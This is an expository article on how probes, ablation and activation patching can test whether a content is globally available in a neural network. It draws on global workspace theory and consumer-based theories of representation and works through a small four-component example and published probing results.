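# Measuring whether a content is globally available inside a neural network: probes, ablation and activation patching

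## What global availability means and what there is to measure

A content is globally available in a neural network when many parts of the network can use it for many purposes. "Content" means what an internal state is about, for example "the country is France". Suppose a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text, is processing a story about a traveller in Marseille. If "the country is France" is globally available, the parts of the model that supply a currency, a capital or a local language can all use it, and so can parts that combine it with other information, such as the year of the story. If it is not globally available, some internal state may still carry it, and one part of the model may even use it, but the other parts cannot.

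To find out what a neural network's internal state carries and what depends on it, researchers train small classifiers on internal states, delete pieces of the network, or transplant a state from one run into another. These methods answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake a positive result from one for an answer to another. Global availability is a term from the science and philosophy of consciousness, and whether any of these methods can show it depends on what counts as global availability.

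### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Bernard Baars developed global workspace theory in the 1980s. As Baars and Franklin (2003) summarise it, the brain is a collection of specialised networks that do most of their work unconsciously, and consciousness is associated with a "global workspace", a short-lived memory whose central contents reach many of these networks at once. This wide distribution is usually called broadcast.

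Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, gave the idea a neural form and used the phrase "global availability" for what the workspace achieves. They proposed that neurons with long-distance connections link at least five kinds of system (perception, action, long-term memory, evaluation and attention), so that systems with no direct connection can access each other's contents. They argued that a brain process can be active and influence behaviour, but its content is available only if the activity becomes strong and lasting enough for multiple other processes to reach it.

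An experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz, which Dehaene and Naccache review, illustrates the difference. People had to say whether a string of characters was green or red, and just before it the word GREEN or RED appeared. They answered faster when word and colour matched. The experimenters then made the two mismatch on 75% of trials, so the word GREEN usually meant that red was coming. People who could see the word used this to answer faster on the mismatches. When a mask kept the word out of awareness, they could not do this and were still faster on matching pairs. The masked word still affected the response, so its meaning must have been represented somewhere in the brain, but people could not put it to a new use.

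The closest concept in philosophy to global availability is Ned Block's access consciousness. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls a state access-conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for rational control of action and for rational control of speech. Meeting all three conditions is sufficient but not necessary. Block gives speech the least weight, so that chimpanzees can qualify. His standard contrast is with blindsight, in which some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. The information influences the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted. Block does not count such guesses as access, but he acknowledges that this is a choice, because access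 comes in degrees and kinds.

Two features of Block's account matter for measurement. First, access is functional and relative to a system. Whether a content is accessible depends on what a representation of it does in the surrounding system, so inspecting one module on its own cannot settle the matter. Second, "poised" describes a disposition. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads it as being disposed to do something in a certain way. On that reading, a content can be available while nothing is using it, so an experimenter who only watches what a network does with a content on one occasion may miss uses that a different task would have brought out.

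The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made availability one of his constraints on conscious representation. In *Précis* (2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, he describes the contents of experience as available to many processing capacities at once, including attention, thought, autobiographical memory, speech and the control of action. He notes that people can attend to a very fine shade of colour and reach for an object that has it, but cannot form a concept of most such shades because perceptual memory cannot hold them. A globally available content therefore need not be available to every capacity. Metzinger also requires that a content belong to a single integrated model of the world, which is a requirement of coherence in addition to availability to many capacities.

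In the standard version of workspace theory, the workspace also has limited capacity, and contents compete to enter it. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, points out that a brain may need this bottleneck to protect its systems from overload, while a high-capacity AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without a special workspace. If he is right, the presence or absence of a bottleneck in a network is not evidence about whether its contents are widely available.

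These accounts share the core of the definition, which is that many parts of a system can use a content for many purposes, whether or not they do. Limited capacity, a single world-model and the particular dynamics of the brain are extra claims, and so is any claim about experience. Dehaene and Naccache hold that global availability is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. Block thinks this conflates two concepts, and he describes conceivable cases of access without experience and of experience without access. A network could satisfy the definition whichever of them is right, because the definition concerns only which parts of a system can use which contents.

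### Parts of a transformer

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, that each layer updates. Papers call this vector the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tests language models for workspace-like properties, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A plainer name for it is "shared state".

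Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. An attention head computes, for each position, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and brings a weighted mixture of information from them into the current position's state. Attention heads are the only route by which information travels from one word to another. An MLP layer (also "feedforward layer") works on one position at a time, taking many weighted sums of the state's numbers and passing them through a nonlinear function. Both kinds write by addition:

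h_new = h_old + output(h_old)

Here h is the shared state. Each component writes to h by adding to it, so an early component's contribution stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it.

At the first layer, the state carries little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, the model usually normalises the state, then multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The final readout turns these scores into a prediction of the next token.

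Contents often correspond to directions in the shared state. A direction is a unit vector u, and the amount of the state that lies along it is the dot product

u · h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_d h_d

where d is the number of entries in the state. If one direction stands for "the country is France", a large value of u · h means that the state carries that content strongly. The weighted sums with which heads and MLP layers begin their work are dot products of the same form. A component can thus pick up what lies along one direction and ignore everything at right angles to it, which is how a single vector can hold many contents for many readers.

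This looks like a natural medium for broadcast, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that a single forward pass, meaning one run from the first layer to the last, contains no genuine recurrent processing. An attention head can only store information for later layers, and cannot make it available to all other heads. This description is correct. In a 40-layer model, a content written at the end of layer 30 can reach at most ten more layers in that pass. The only loop occurs between passes, when the model appends each word it produces to its input and runs again. Chalmers counts this as a limited form of recurrence.

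The objection defeats global availability only if feedback is part of the concept itself, and not just part of how the brain realises it. Dehaene and Naccache require two-way connections between a group of neurons and the workspace so that activity can sustain itself long enough for other systems to reach it. Adding content to a shared state keeps it within reach of other components without a loop. Neither Block's definition nor Metzinger's list of capacities mentions feedback. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes a similar view. The broadcast it reports, through a set of states it calls the J-space, happens within one feedforward pass, and the paper lists this as one of the differences from the brain. The objection does affect the definition in one way, because "many components" has to mean many of those that could receive the content, given the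 layer and position where it appears.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Reports that a network "represents" something can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that the state encodes the content. This means that the content affects the state, so some procedure, however complicated, could recover it. Encoding in this sense is easy to achieve. The bare token "Marseille" encodes the country, since anyone with a table of cities and countries can look it up. The full record of a chess game encodes the final position of every piece, even if no one has worked it out. The lengths of certain nerve fibres in the auditory system reflect the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. Dehaene and Naccache use this as an example of information that the nervous system holds only in its wiring, never in active form, and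 that people therefore cannot become conscious of. Active encoding is not enough for global availability either. In the workspace model described in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, the firing of visual areas must explicitly represent the content, this activity must be long and intense enough to reach a second stage of processing, and self-sustaining activity must then arise across distant regions.

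A stronger claim is that the content is easy to read out, meaning that a simple procedure recovers it. In practice, "simple" nearly always means linear, so the procedure compares a weighted sum of the state's numbers with a threshold. A content can be fully encoded and still fail this standard. For example, if a state holds two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the content is whether they are equal, the state determines the answer, but a weighted sum with a threshold gets at most three of the four combinations right. Ease of readout describes how the state relates to a classifier that the researcher chose and that is not part of the network.

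If something uses a content, at least one component of the network would have produced a different output had the content been different. Such a component is a consumer of the content. Philosophers dispute how much more a component must do to count as using a content, and on consumer-based theories of representation a state is not about anything until something uses it in the right way. A content with only one consumer may be used very narrowly. In another experiment that Dehaene and Naccache discuss, people reached for objects whose apparent size was distorted by a visual illusion. They misjudged the size because of the illusion, but their fingers opened to nearly the true width. Some motor system had the accurate size, and the people could not report it.

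Global availability requires that many components can use the content, and for different purposes. Fifty attention heads that all copy "France" to the same place do not meet this requirement, because they all serve the same purpose. One prompt exercises only some of the uses that a content could have, so evidence of availability has to come from a range of tasks.

Among the four claims, wide use implies some use, and use implies encoding, because a component cannot use a content that its input does not encode. Almost nothing follows in the other direction. A state can encode a content in a form that is very easy to read out without any component ever reading it. Use does not imply easy readout either, since a component with a nonlinear step can respond to whether two numbers are equal even though no linear classifier can recover that fact reliably.

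### A four-component example

The network below is a made-up example. It is untrained and far smaller than any transformer, but we know all of its wiring, which we never do when we start studying a trained model.

Two contents, x and y, vary independently, and each is either +1 or −1. One might think of x as the country in a story (+1 for France, −1 for Japan) and of y as the period (+1 for the present, −1 for the past). The shared state has four entries:

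(s1, s2, s3, s4) = (x, x, x, y)

Four components, A to D, use this state. The function sign returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero.

| Component | Computes | Reads | Output in an undisturbed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sign(s1) | s1 | x |
| B | sign(s1) · s4 | s1 and s4 | x · y |
| C | sign(2 · s1 + s2) | s1 and s2 | x |
| D | s4 | s4 | y |

When x = +1 and y = −1, the state is (1, 1, 1, −1). A gives +1, B gives −1, C computes 2 + 1 = 3 and gives +1, and D gives −1.

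No component reads s3, although it always equals s1. The content x enters A, B and C, and the content y enters B and D. A and C compute their outputs differently, but the outputs agree in every undisturbed run. Only B combines x and y. It outputs +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, a distinction that no linear classifier could recover from the two numbers.

An output of 0 counts as no answer. It never occurs while the state is intact, because s1 is always +1 or −1 and 2 · s1 + s2 is always +3 or −3, but it can occur once an experimenter alters the entries. The example leaves out layers and positions. All four components read the same state at the same moment, and none of them writes back to it. In a transformer, A would write its output to the shared state, where later components could read it.

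## When a component counts as using a content

In the four-component example, the entry s3 always equals x, the country in the story, and no component reads it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a state represents anything. On informational accounts, a state is about whatever it reliably indicates, so s3 represents the country. On consumer-based accounts, a state is about something only because another part of the system responds to it, so s3 represents nothing. Finding the correlation is therefore enough for an experimenter who accepts an informational account, but one who accepts a consumer-based account must also find a part that responds to the state and show what it does with it.

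### Carrying information

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains a weak sense of information in which one thing carries information about another when its being in some state raises the probability that the other is in some state. Smoke coming from the windows, for example, raises the probability that the house is on fire. To show that a network's internal state carries information about the country, an experimenter has to show that the state varies with the country over a suitable range of texts, and that the correlation is not due to chance in the sample.

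Taken alone, this condition is far too permissive. In the interdisciplinary review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and causes represent their effects as readily as effects represent their causes. The condition also doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image may reach to the left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents the object's location, even though their internal states carry as much information about it as anyone else's.

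The same problem would arise in a language model. Suppose a direction is active for stories set in France and occasionally for stories set in Geneva. To count the Geneva cases as errors, we need a reason to say that the direction represents "the setting is France" and not "the setting is France or Geneva". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Choosing the content that correlates most strongly with the direction's activity does not solve it, because a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts. Shea adds that a neural state usually correlates most strongly with other neural states, its immediate causes and effects, and that an animal may rely on a weak correlation when its life depends on noticing a predator.

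Dretske's later theory, from 1988, is more demanding. An animal might learn, through reward, to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light indicates a peanut there. The light carries information about many things, but only its correlation with the peanut explains why the animal kept the habit, and on this theory that correlation gives the animal's new internal state its content. To show the same in a network, an experimenter would need evidence that training preserved a response because an internal state correlated with the content. The experimenter could train a second network on text in which the correlation fails and see whether the response still develops.

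### Content fixed by what the consumer needs

On Ruth Millikan's account, as Shea summarises it, a state's consumer is a part of the system that takes the state as input and acts on it, and the state's content is the condition under which that action does its job. Millikan understands the job in evolutionary terms, as whatever led responses of that kind to promote survival and reproduction in the past. Philosophers call theories that tie content to functions with a history "teleosemantic".

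Millikan's standard example is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance whose direction and duration vary with the direction and distance of the nectar, and the bees that watch it fly off accordingly. Two seconds of waggling straight up might send them 400 metres toward the sun. This response helped ancestral colonies because there was nectar at that location, so the dance means that there is nectar there. Other facts also had to hold, such as constant gravity, and the flight served larger ends, such as the survival of the hive. Millikan excludes these from the dance's meaning by asking for the least detailed explanation of why this particular response to this particular dance succeeded.

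*Teleosemantics* describes vervet monkeys in Kenya that have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear these calls respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. A call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive, so a leopard call with no leopard nearby is a false alarm, however often it happens. The success condition can even be rare, since the function of sperm is to fertilise an ovum although most never do.

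This gives the Geneva cases a different reading. If a component responds to the state by raising the score of the word "euro", that response would have improved predictions during training for stories set in France and worsened them for stories set in Geneva, where people pay in Swiss francs. The state is then false when it occurs in a story set in Geneva.

Under Millikan's account, an experiment has to show more than a change in output. The experimenter has to identify the consumer, record how it responds to the state, and establish which condition made that response successful while the network was learning. Intervening on the trained network can reveal the consumer and its response, but the success condition is a fact about the past, so establishing it requires evidence about training, such as the training texts or copies of the model saved at different stages. Shea also requires that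 the state carried correlational information about the condition at the time of selection.

### Shea's account: use without a separate consumer

Shea thinks consumer-based theories work well for animal signals, where the sender, signal and receiver are plainly separate. He doubts that they extend to brains, because behaviour there depends on several representations interacting through feedforward, feedback and sideways connections, and there may be no subsystem that takes them all in and produces the behaviour. If we instead treat each stage of processing as the consumer of the stage before it, its outputs are further representations, and Shea sees no clear way to define success for it without circularity. He cites the philosopher Rosa Cao on the difficulty of identifying consumers in the brain in a principled way.

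Shea's own theory, varitel semantics, starts from a system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly across varied circumstances and that some process has stabilised. That process may be natural selection, learning with feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. A state represents a condition if it carries correlational information about that condition and this information plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task function. "Unmediated" means that the explanation does not depend on the state's correlation with something else. Shea also allows a second kind of content, based on structure, as when distances between points on a map correspond to distances on the ground.

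Shea therefore requires that a state be used, but not that there be a consumer, a single subsystem whose response fixes the state's content. A state that makes no difference to performance cannot help explain it, so s3 still represents nothing. To establish that a state represents a content, the experimenter has to show that the network performs some task across varied inputs, that training produced this ability, that the state correlates with the content, and that the correlation helps explain the success, which is usually the hardest step. Good evidence for this last condition would be that performance on currency questions falls when the state no longer tracks the country, but not when it loses some other correlation.

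### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns conditions like these into tests on language models. The tests split a model at a chosen layer and position. The upstream part turns a text s into a state h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into an output. The states produced over a whole task represent a property Z, such as the country, if they carry information about Z, if the model uses that information for the task, and if a state could in principle misrepresent Z. Harding presents these conditions as building blocks that rival theories can adapt, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

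The information criterion needs only a linear probe or some other classifier that predicts Z well from states it did not see in training. The relevant quantity is the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the state. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is never smaller than H(Z | h). A low error therefore guarantees that the mutual information is at least a certain size.

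To test use, the experimenter removes the information and watches the output. The obstacle is that nobody knows in what form the downstream part reads the information. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for it. An intervention a, which changes the state h(s) into a(h(s)), counts as removing information about Z if

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

for every successful probe g that could plausibly resemble the way the downstream part reads Z. Here H is the uncertainty in the probe's prediction. A probe that gives France 99% and Japan 1% has an uncertainty of about 0.08 bits, and at 50% each it has 1 bit. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly as they were. Otherwise, an experimenter who meant to remove the number of a noun might also scramble the grammatical structure of the sentence, and would credit the damage to the wrong property.

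In the four-component example, probes can read x from s1, s2 or s3. Setting only s3 to zero does not count as removing x, because probes on s1 and s2 remain as accurate as before. No output changes, but this is not evidence that x is unused. Setting all three to zero does count as removing x. Components A, B and C then give no answer, while D still outputs y.

The output also has to get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding illustrates this with a referee's example in which a model, given the words "the man with the children", assigns 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular or plural, removing that information should push the two verbs toward 50% each. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output has changed, but it still favors the singular verb.

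Researchers can test whether an internal state misrepresents something by correcting the state and checking how the output changes. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher blames an internal state that represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the state so that probes classify the word as a noun, and changes nothing else. If the explanation is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

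Harding describes the project as a form of Cao's "representational pragmatism". The project draws on Cao's paper *Putting Representations to Use* (2022), which observes that it is easier to say what task a trained network performs than what task an organism performs, since developers train the network toward an explicit objective. Cao's slides for a talk that year, *What are representations for?* (2022), separate several notions that are all called "representation". They include activity patterns that researchers identify by their covariance with some variable, and anything that plays a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user. On a 2025 podcast from The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, Cao said that scientists may keep the word for things that have little to do with mental representations, as long as they do not switch between meanings and claim an explanation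 they do not have.

To test whether a component uses a content, a researcher has to name the user and the task. Baker and colleagues give a deliberately minimal definition of the user as the process or entity that the representation feeds into and that performs the task. The experiment then has to show that the state feeds into that process and that the process depends on the state to perform the task.

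### The experimenter's probe is a consumer too

This definition is loose enough to count the experimenter's own probe as a consumer. A classifier that predicts the country from s3 takes a state as input and performs a task with it, and someone built it for that purpose. If any consumer is enough, then s3 represents the country after all, because the probe consumes it.

Baker and colleagues accept that the user of a representation can be outside the system that contains it. For example, a security system might use recordings of a person's brain activity as a signature to identify them, whatever that activity represented in the brain. In such cases the content can change with the user. A probe can therefore make s3 a representation for the researcher without making it one for the network. This is not enough for global availability, which is a claim about the network's own parts.

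Many researchers reply by restricting the probe. Neuroscientists who decode brain activity often use only decoders that the brain could implement, which in practice are usually linear. A restricted probe is a better model of a component that reads the network's state, but it still shows only that such a component could have read it.

Harding limits the probe to determining what the experimenter removes in the test for use. The downstream part of the network then produces the output. If that output gets worse in the expected way, something inside the network was using the content.

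The weak point of this reply is the choice of probes. If none of them resembles the way the network reads the content, the intervention may remove the wrong thing, leave the output intact and produce a false negative. If the probes for other properties are poor, the intervention may damage those properties unnoticed and produce a false positive. Harding calls it an open problem which probes qualify, and suggests that until there is a better answer, researchers train many successful probes for each property and treat them as a sample of the ways the network might read it.

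### Which parts of a trained network are consumers

Consumer-based accounts fit transformers better than they fit brains. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and each attention head or MLP layer takes its input from the shared state at a known point. An attention head therefore matches Shea's description of a consumer as an identifiable subsystem that takes representations as input and generates outputs in response.

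It is less clear how finely to divide the network into components. A model with 40 layers of 30 attention heads has 1,200 components if each head counts as one, but 40 if each attention layer does. Harding's method treats everything after the cut as one downstream system, so it can show that something uses a content but not how many things do. The definition from Baker and colleagues partly answers this by tying the consumer to a task. If the task is supplying a currency, the consumer is whichever group of components supplies it. The number of consumers still depends on the unit, so two counts are comparable only if the researchers counted the same kind of unit.

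Shea's worry about circularity applies here too, since a head's output is one more vector for later components to read. But a language model has an external standard of success that a stage of processing in the brain lacks. Training measures the error of the final prediction, so an experimenter can test whether a head's response to a state reduces that error without first deciding what the head's output represents. Sometimes a head reduces the error only together with a later MLP layer, in which case the pair is the better candidate for the consumer.

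Whether training gives components functions at all is a harder question. Millikan's functions come originally from natural selection. She extends them to learned states through derived functions, which a device inherits from the mechanism that produced it. Shea gives the example of a mechanism in infants that evolved to track familiar people by their faces. When it learns the face of baby Zeb's father, the new state has the derived function of tracking that man. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) stresses that such a device may be unable to do its job if the mechanism that produced it was working under abnormal conditions.

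Shea objects that much learning is too general to settle what a state is supposed to track. A brain can learn a loon's song through a general ability to find patterns in sound, but that ability does not settle whether the new state is supposed to track loons, one particular loon, or a pattern in the sound. Training a language model is at least as general. Its aim is to predict the next token of any text, which does not by itself settle whether a component is supposed to track France, French-speaking places, or the word "Marseille".

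One reply is that learning can confer functions directly. Millikan thinks it does so when the learning is itself a form of selection, and she counts learning by reward as a case. Shea's broader category of learning with feedback fits language models better, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, stabilises responses that reduce error without choosing among rival components. It repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. A component then has a specific function if its response reduced errors on particular inputs and a single condition explains why.

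This works best for abilities that training rewarded directly. Harding notes that developers first train a model on general text and then tune it toward a different objective. It is also uncertain whether learning from examples in a prompt, which changes no weights, counts as a stabilising process. If a component does something useful only in such tasks, it may have no history that gives it that function.

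In the Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no evolutionary history, so on teleosemantic theories he has no representations. Shea replies that at that moment there is also no successful behaviour for representations to explain, and that both could arise once the duplicate starts to learn. A network whose weights matched those of a trained model by pure chance would be a similar case. Every probe, deletion and transplant would give the same result on both networks, so these methods can show that a component depends on a state but not that the component has a function.

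### Actual use and readiness for use

Availability, or what Chalmers calls "availability for global control", is a disposition. Baker and colleagues give a case where it differs from actual use. A person memorises a foreign phrase by its sound, without knowing its meaning. At first the stored phrase has almost no effect on what the person does, but as they learn the language, it comes to guide their replies.

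The definition of global availability concerns what a network's existing components can do, so the weights have to stay fixed. Developers can often retrain a network for a new task that relies on a content the original network contained in an easily readable form but never used. If such retraining were allowed, any content that a new component could learn to read would count as available, and availability would differ little from ease of readout.

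With the weights fixed, researchers can test a disposition by holding the content constant and varying the task. Suppose a story mentions that a traveller has arrived in Marseille, and different versions of the prompt end by asking for the currency, the capital or the language people speak there. Since attention heads read only the current position and earlier ones, the internal state at "Marseille" is identical in every version, and any difference in what happens to the content comes from components at later positions. This does not hold if the question comes before the story, because the state at "Marseille" may then reflect the question. Setting the story in 1990 makes the currency question harder, because the model must combine the country with the year to arrive at the franc.

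No list of tasks covers everything a disposition includes, so the conclusion always goes beyond the data. A failure is also ambiguous. If the model cannot name the currency, the content may not have reached the component that supplies currencies, or the model may not know France's currency. If the model answers correctly when the prompt names France but fails when it has to get the country from "Marseille", it knows the currency, but the content was not available to the component that supplies it.

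The tasks must also require components that the content can physically reach. Baker and colleagues note the same limit in the brain, where one area cannot use a state in another area if that state cannot influence it, or cannot influence it quickly enough.

### From one consumer to many

None of these accounts requires a representation to have more than one consumer. Honeybee dances would mean what they do even if only the bees watching them used them. In the four-component example, if A were the only component and training had given it the job of tracking the country, s1 would still represent the country. Harding's test for use requires only that one part of the downstream system depend on the content enough to affect the output.

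Global availability needs many consumers with different purposes, and consumer-based accounts raise the further question of whether they all use the same content. A component that raises the score of "euro" should respond in the same way to France, Spain and Germany. By Millikan's standard, the condition it needs is that the country uses the euro. A component that raises the score of "Paris" needs the country to be France. The two components use different contents, though they may read the same direction.

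Shea's approach handles this more easily because it identifies the content that explains the system's success across its tasks. "The country is France" explains why the model gets the currency, the capital and the language right, while "the country uses the euro" explains only the currency answer. But this works only if the tasks are varied enough to distinguish the candidate contents. An experimenter who replaces France with Spain will see the capital change and the currency stay the same, and could wrongly conclude that the currency component does not use the country. Replacing France with Japan changes the capital, the currency and the language.

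## Linear probes: what decodability shows

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a content from the shared state. Researchers often start with probes because they take little compute and leave the network unchanged. The probe's accuracy on new texts measures how decodable the content is. High decodability is good evidence that the state carries the content in a simple form, but much weaker evidence that any component uses it.

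### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the shared state carries the country of a story, either France or Japan. They collect a few thousand stories and label each story 1 for France or 0 for Japan. They run the network on every story and record the shared state h at one layer and one position, such as the last word.

The probe has one weight for each entry of h, plus a constant b. It computes

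p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and p is the probability it gives to France. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of 5 gives 0.993.

Training can start with all the weights at zero. Each story adds a penalty, which is −log p for a French story and −log(1 − p) for a Japanese one. Giving the right country 99% costs 0.01, giving it 50% costs 0.69, and giving it 1% costs 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the average penalty in small steps. For a single story, the step is

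w_new = w_old + η · (label − p) · h

where η is a small number that sets the step size. If the probe gives France 30% on a French story, the weights move toward that story's state. If it gives France 30% on a Japanese story, they move away from the state, by less than half as much. After many steps, the unit vector w/|w| is a candidate for the direction along which the network encodes the country.

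The experimenter then scores the probe on stories left out of training. This step is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any set of labels. If the state has 4,000 entries and there are 1,000 training stories, some linear probe will nearly always sort those stories perfectly, even if the labels come from coin flips.

The score also needs a point of comparison. If 80% of the stories are set in France, a probe that always answers "France" scores 80%. If the same cities appear in the training and test stories, a probe can score well by memorising a country for each city name. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, avoided this by ensuring that no word that reveals a label appeared in both the training and the test data.

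A probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the content. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may succeed by recognizing the words themselves. The paper also cautions against ranking contents by probe score. In wav2vec2, a model of spoken language, probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3%, but this does not mean that the model relies more on who is speaking than on what they say.

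### Probing the four-component example

In the four-component example, the shared state is (x, x, x, y) and no component reads s3. A probe trained on s3 alone can still reach 100% accuracy, for example with a weight of 5 and a score of 5x. Probes on s1 or s2 do equally well. If the probe is trained on the whole state, the first three weights receive identical updates because the three entries are equal in every run. The weights might end up at (2, 2, 2, 0), which gives a score of 6x. We cannot tell from this probe that three components read s1 and none reads s3.

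The product x · y is harder. Suppose the four combinations of x and y are equally common and the probe has to predict whether x and y are equal. Since the first three entries are all x, any linear score on the state reduces to a·x + c·y + b. The probe is right when this score has the same sign as x · y, so we can multiply the two to get a margin that is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones:

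| x | y | x · y | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | a + c + b |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −a − c + b |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −a + c − b |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | a − c − b |

The four margins always add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and the best linear rule gets only three of the four cases right (75%). For example, a = 1, c = 1, b = −1 gives the margins 1, −3, 1 and 1.

Training does not find this rule. The penalty for a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which curves upward, so the average penalty for four margins that add up to zero is lowest when they are all zero. The fitted probe therefore has a = b = c = 0 and gives 50% to every state, which leaves its accuracy at chance and its average penalty at 0.69. The 75% rule has a higher average penalty, about 1.00, because it gives a high probability to the wrong answer in one case.

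A nonlinear probe with two hidden units decodes the product with 100% accuracy. One unit computes max(0, x + y) and the other max(0, −x − y). Their sum is 2 when x and y are equal and 0 when they differ, so a threshold at 1 separates the two cases. But the state contains x and y, not their product, so the probe computes the product itself, as component B does inside the network.

### Control tasks and selectivity

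Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a high score is due to the probe itself. They trained probes to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, using the internal states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. In the country example, a control task might label every story about Marseille "Japan". No rule connects the words to the labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Then

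selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang's results for four of their probes, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

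All four probes were about equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learned the random tags almost perfectly, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change the order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to decode from it.

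Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a real part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A state that makes a word easy to identify also makes the word's random label easy to learn, so selectivity depends on the state as well as the probe. It is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same state than for comparing states.

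The control also has to match the shortcut the experimenter suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

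A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that a state genuinely encodes a property. This may be right about encoding, but selectivity cannot distinguish s1 from s3. The two entries are equal in every run, so any score computed from recorded states alone will be the same for both.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks is open to similar errors, and recommend running every analysis on networks with random weights as well. If B random networks serve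 as the baseline, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

so with 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues compared linear probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of it. The probes used 1,000 sentences from film reviews to predict whether each review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random copies. When the probes predicted grammatical tags, only those on the middle layers beat the random networks. In a third experiment, on the small language model Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent single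 tokens before the first layer) and randomised only the layers after them. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random layers at first, and clearly better by the last layers.

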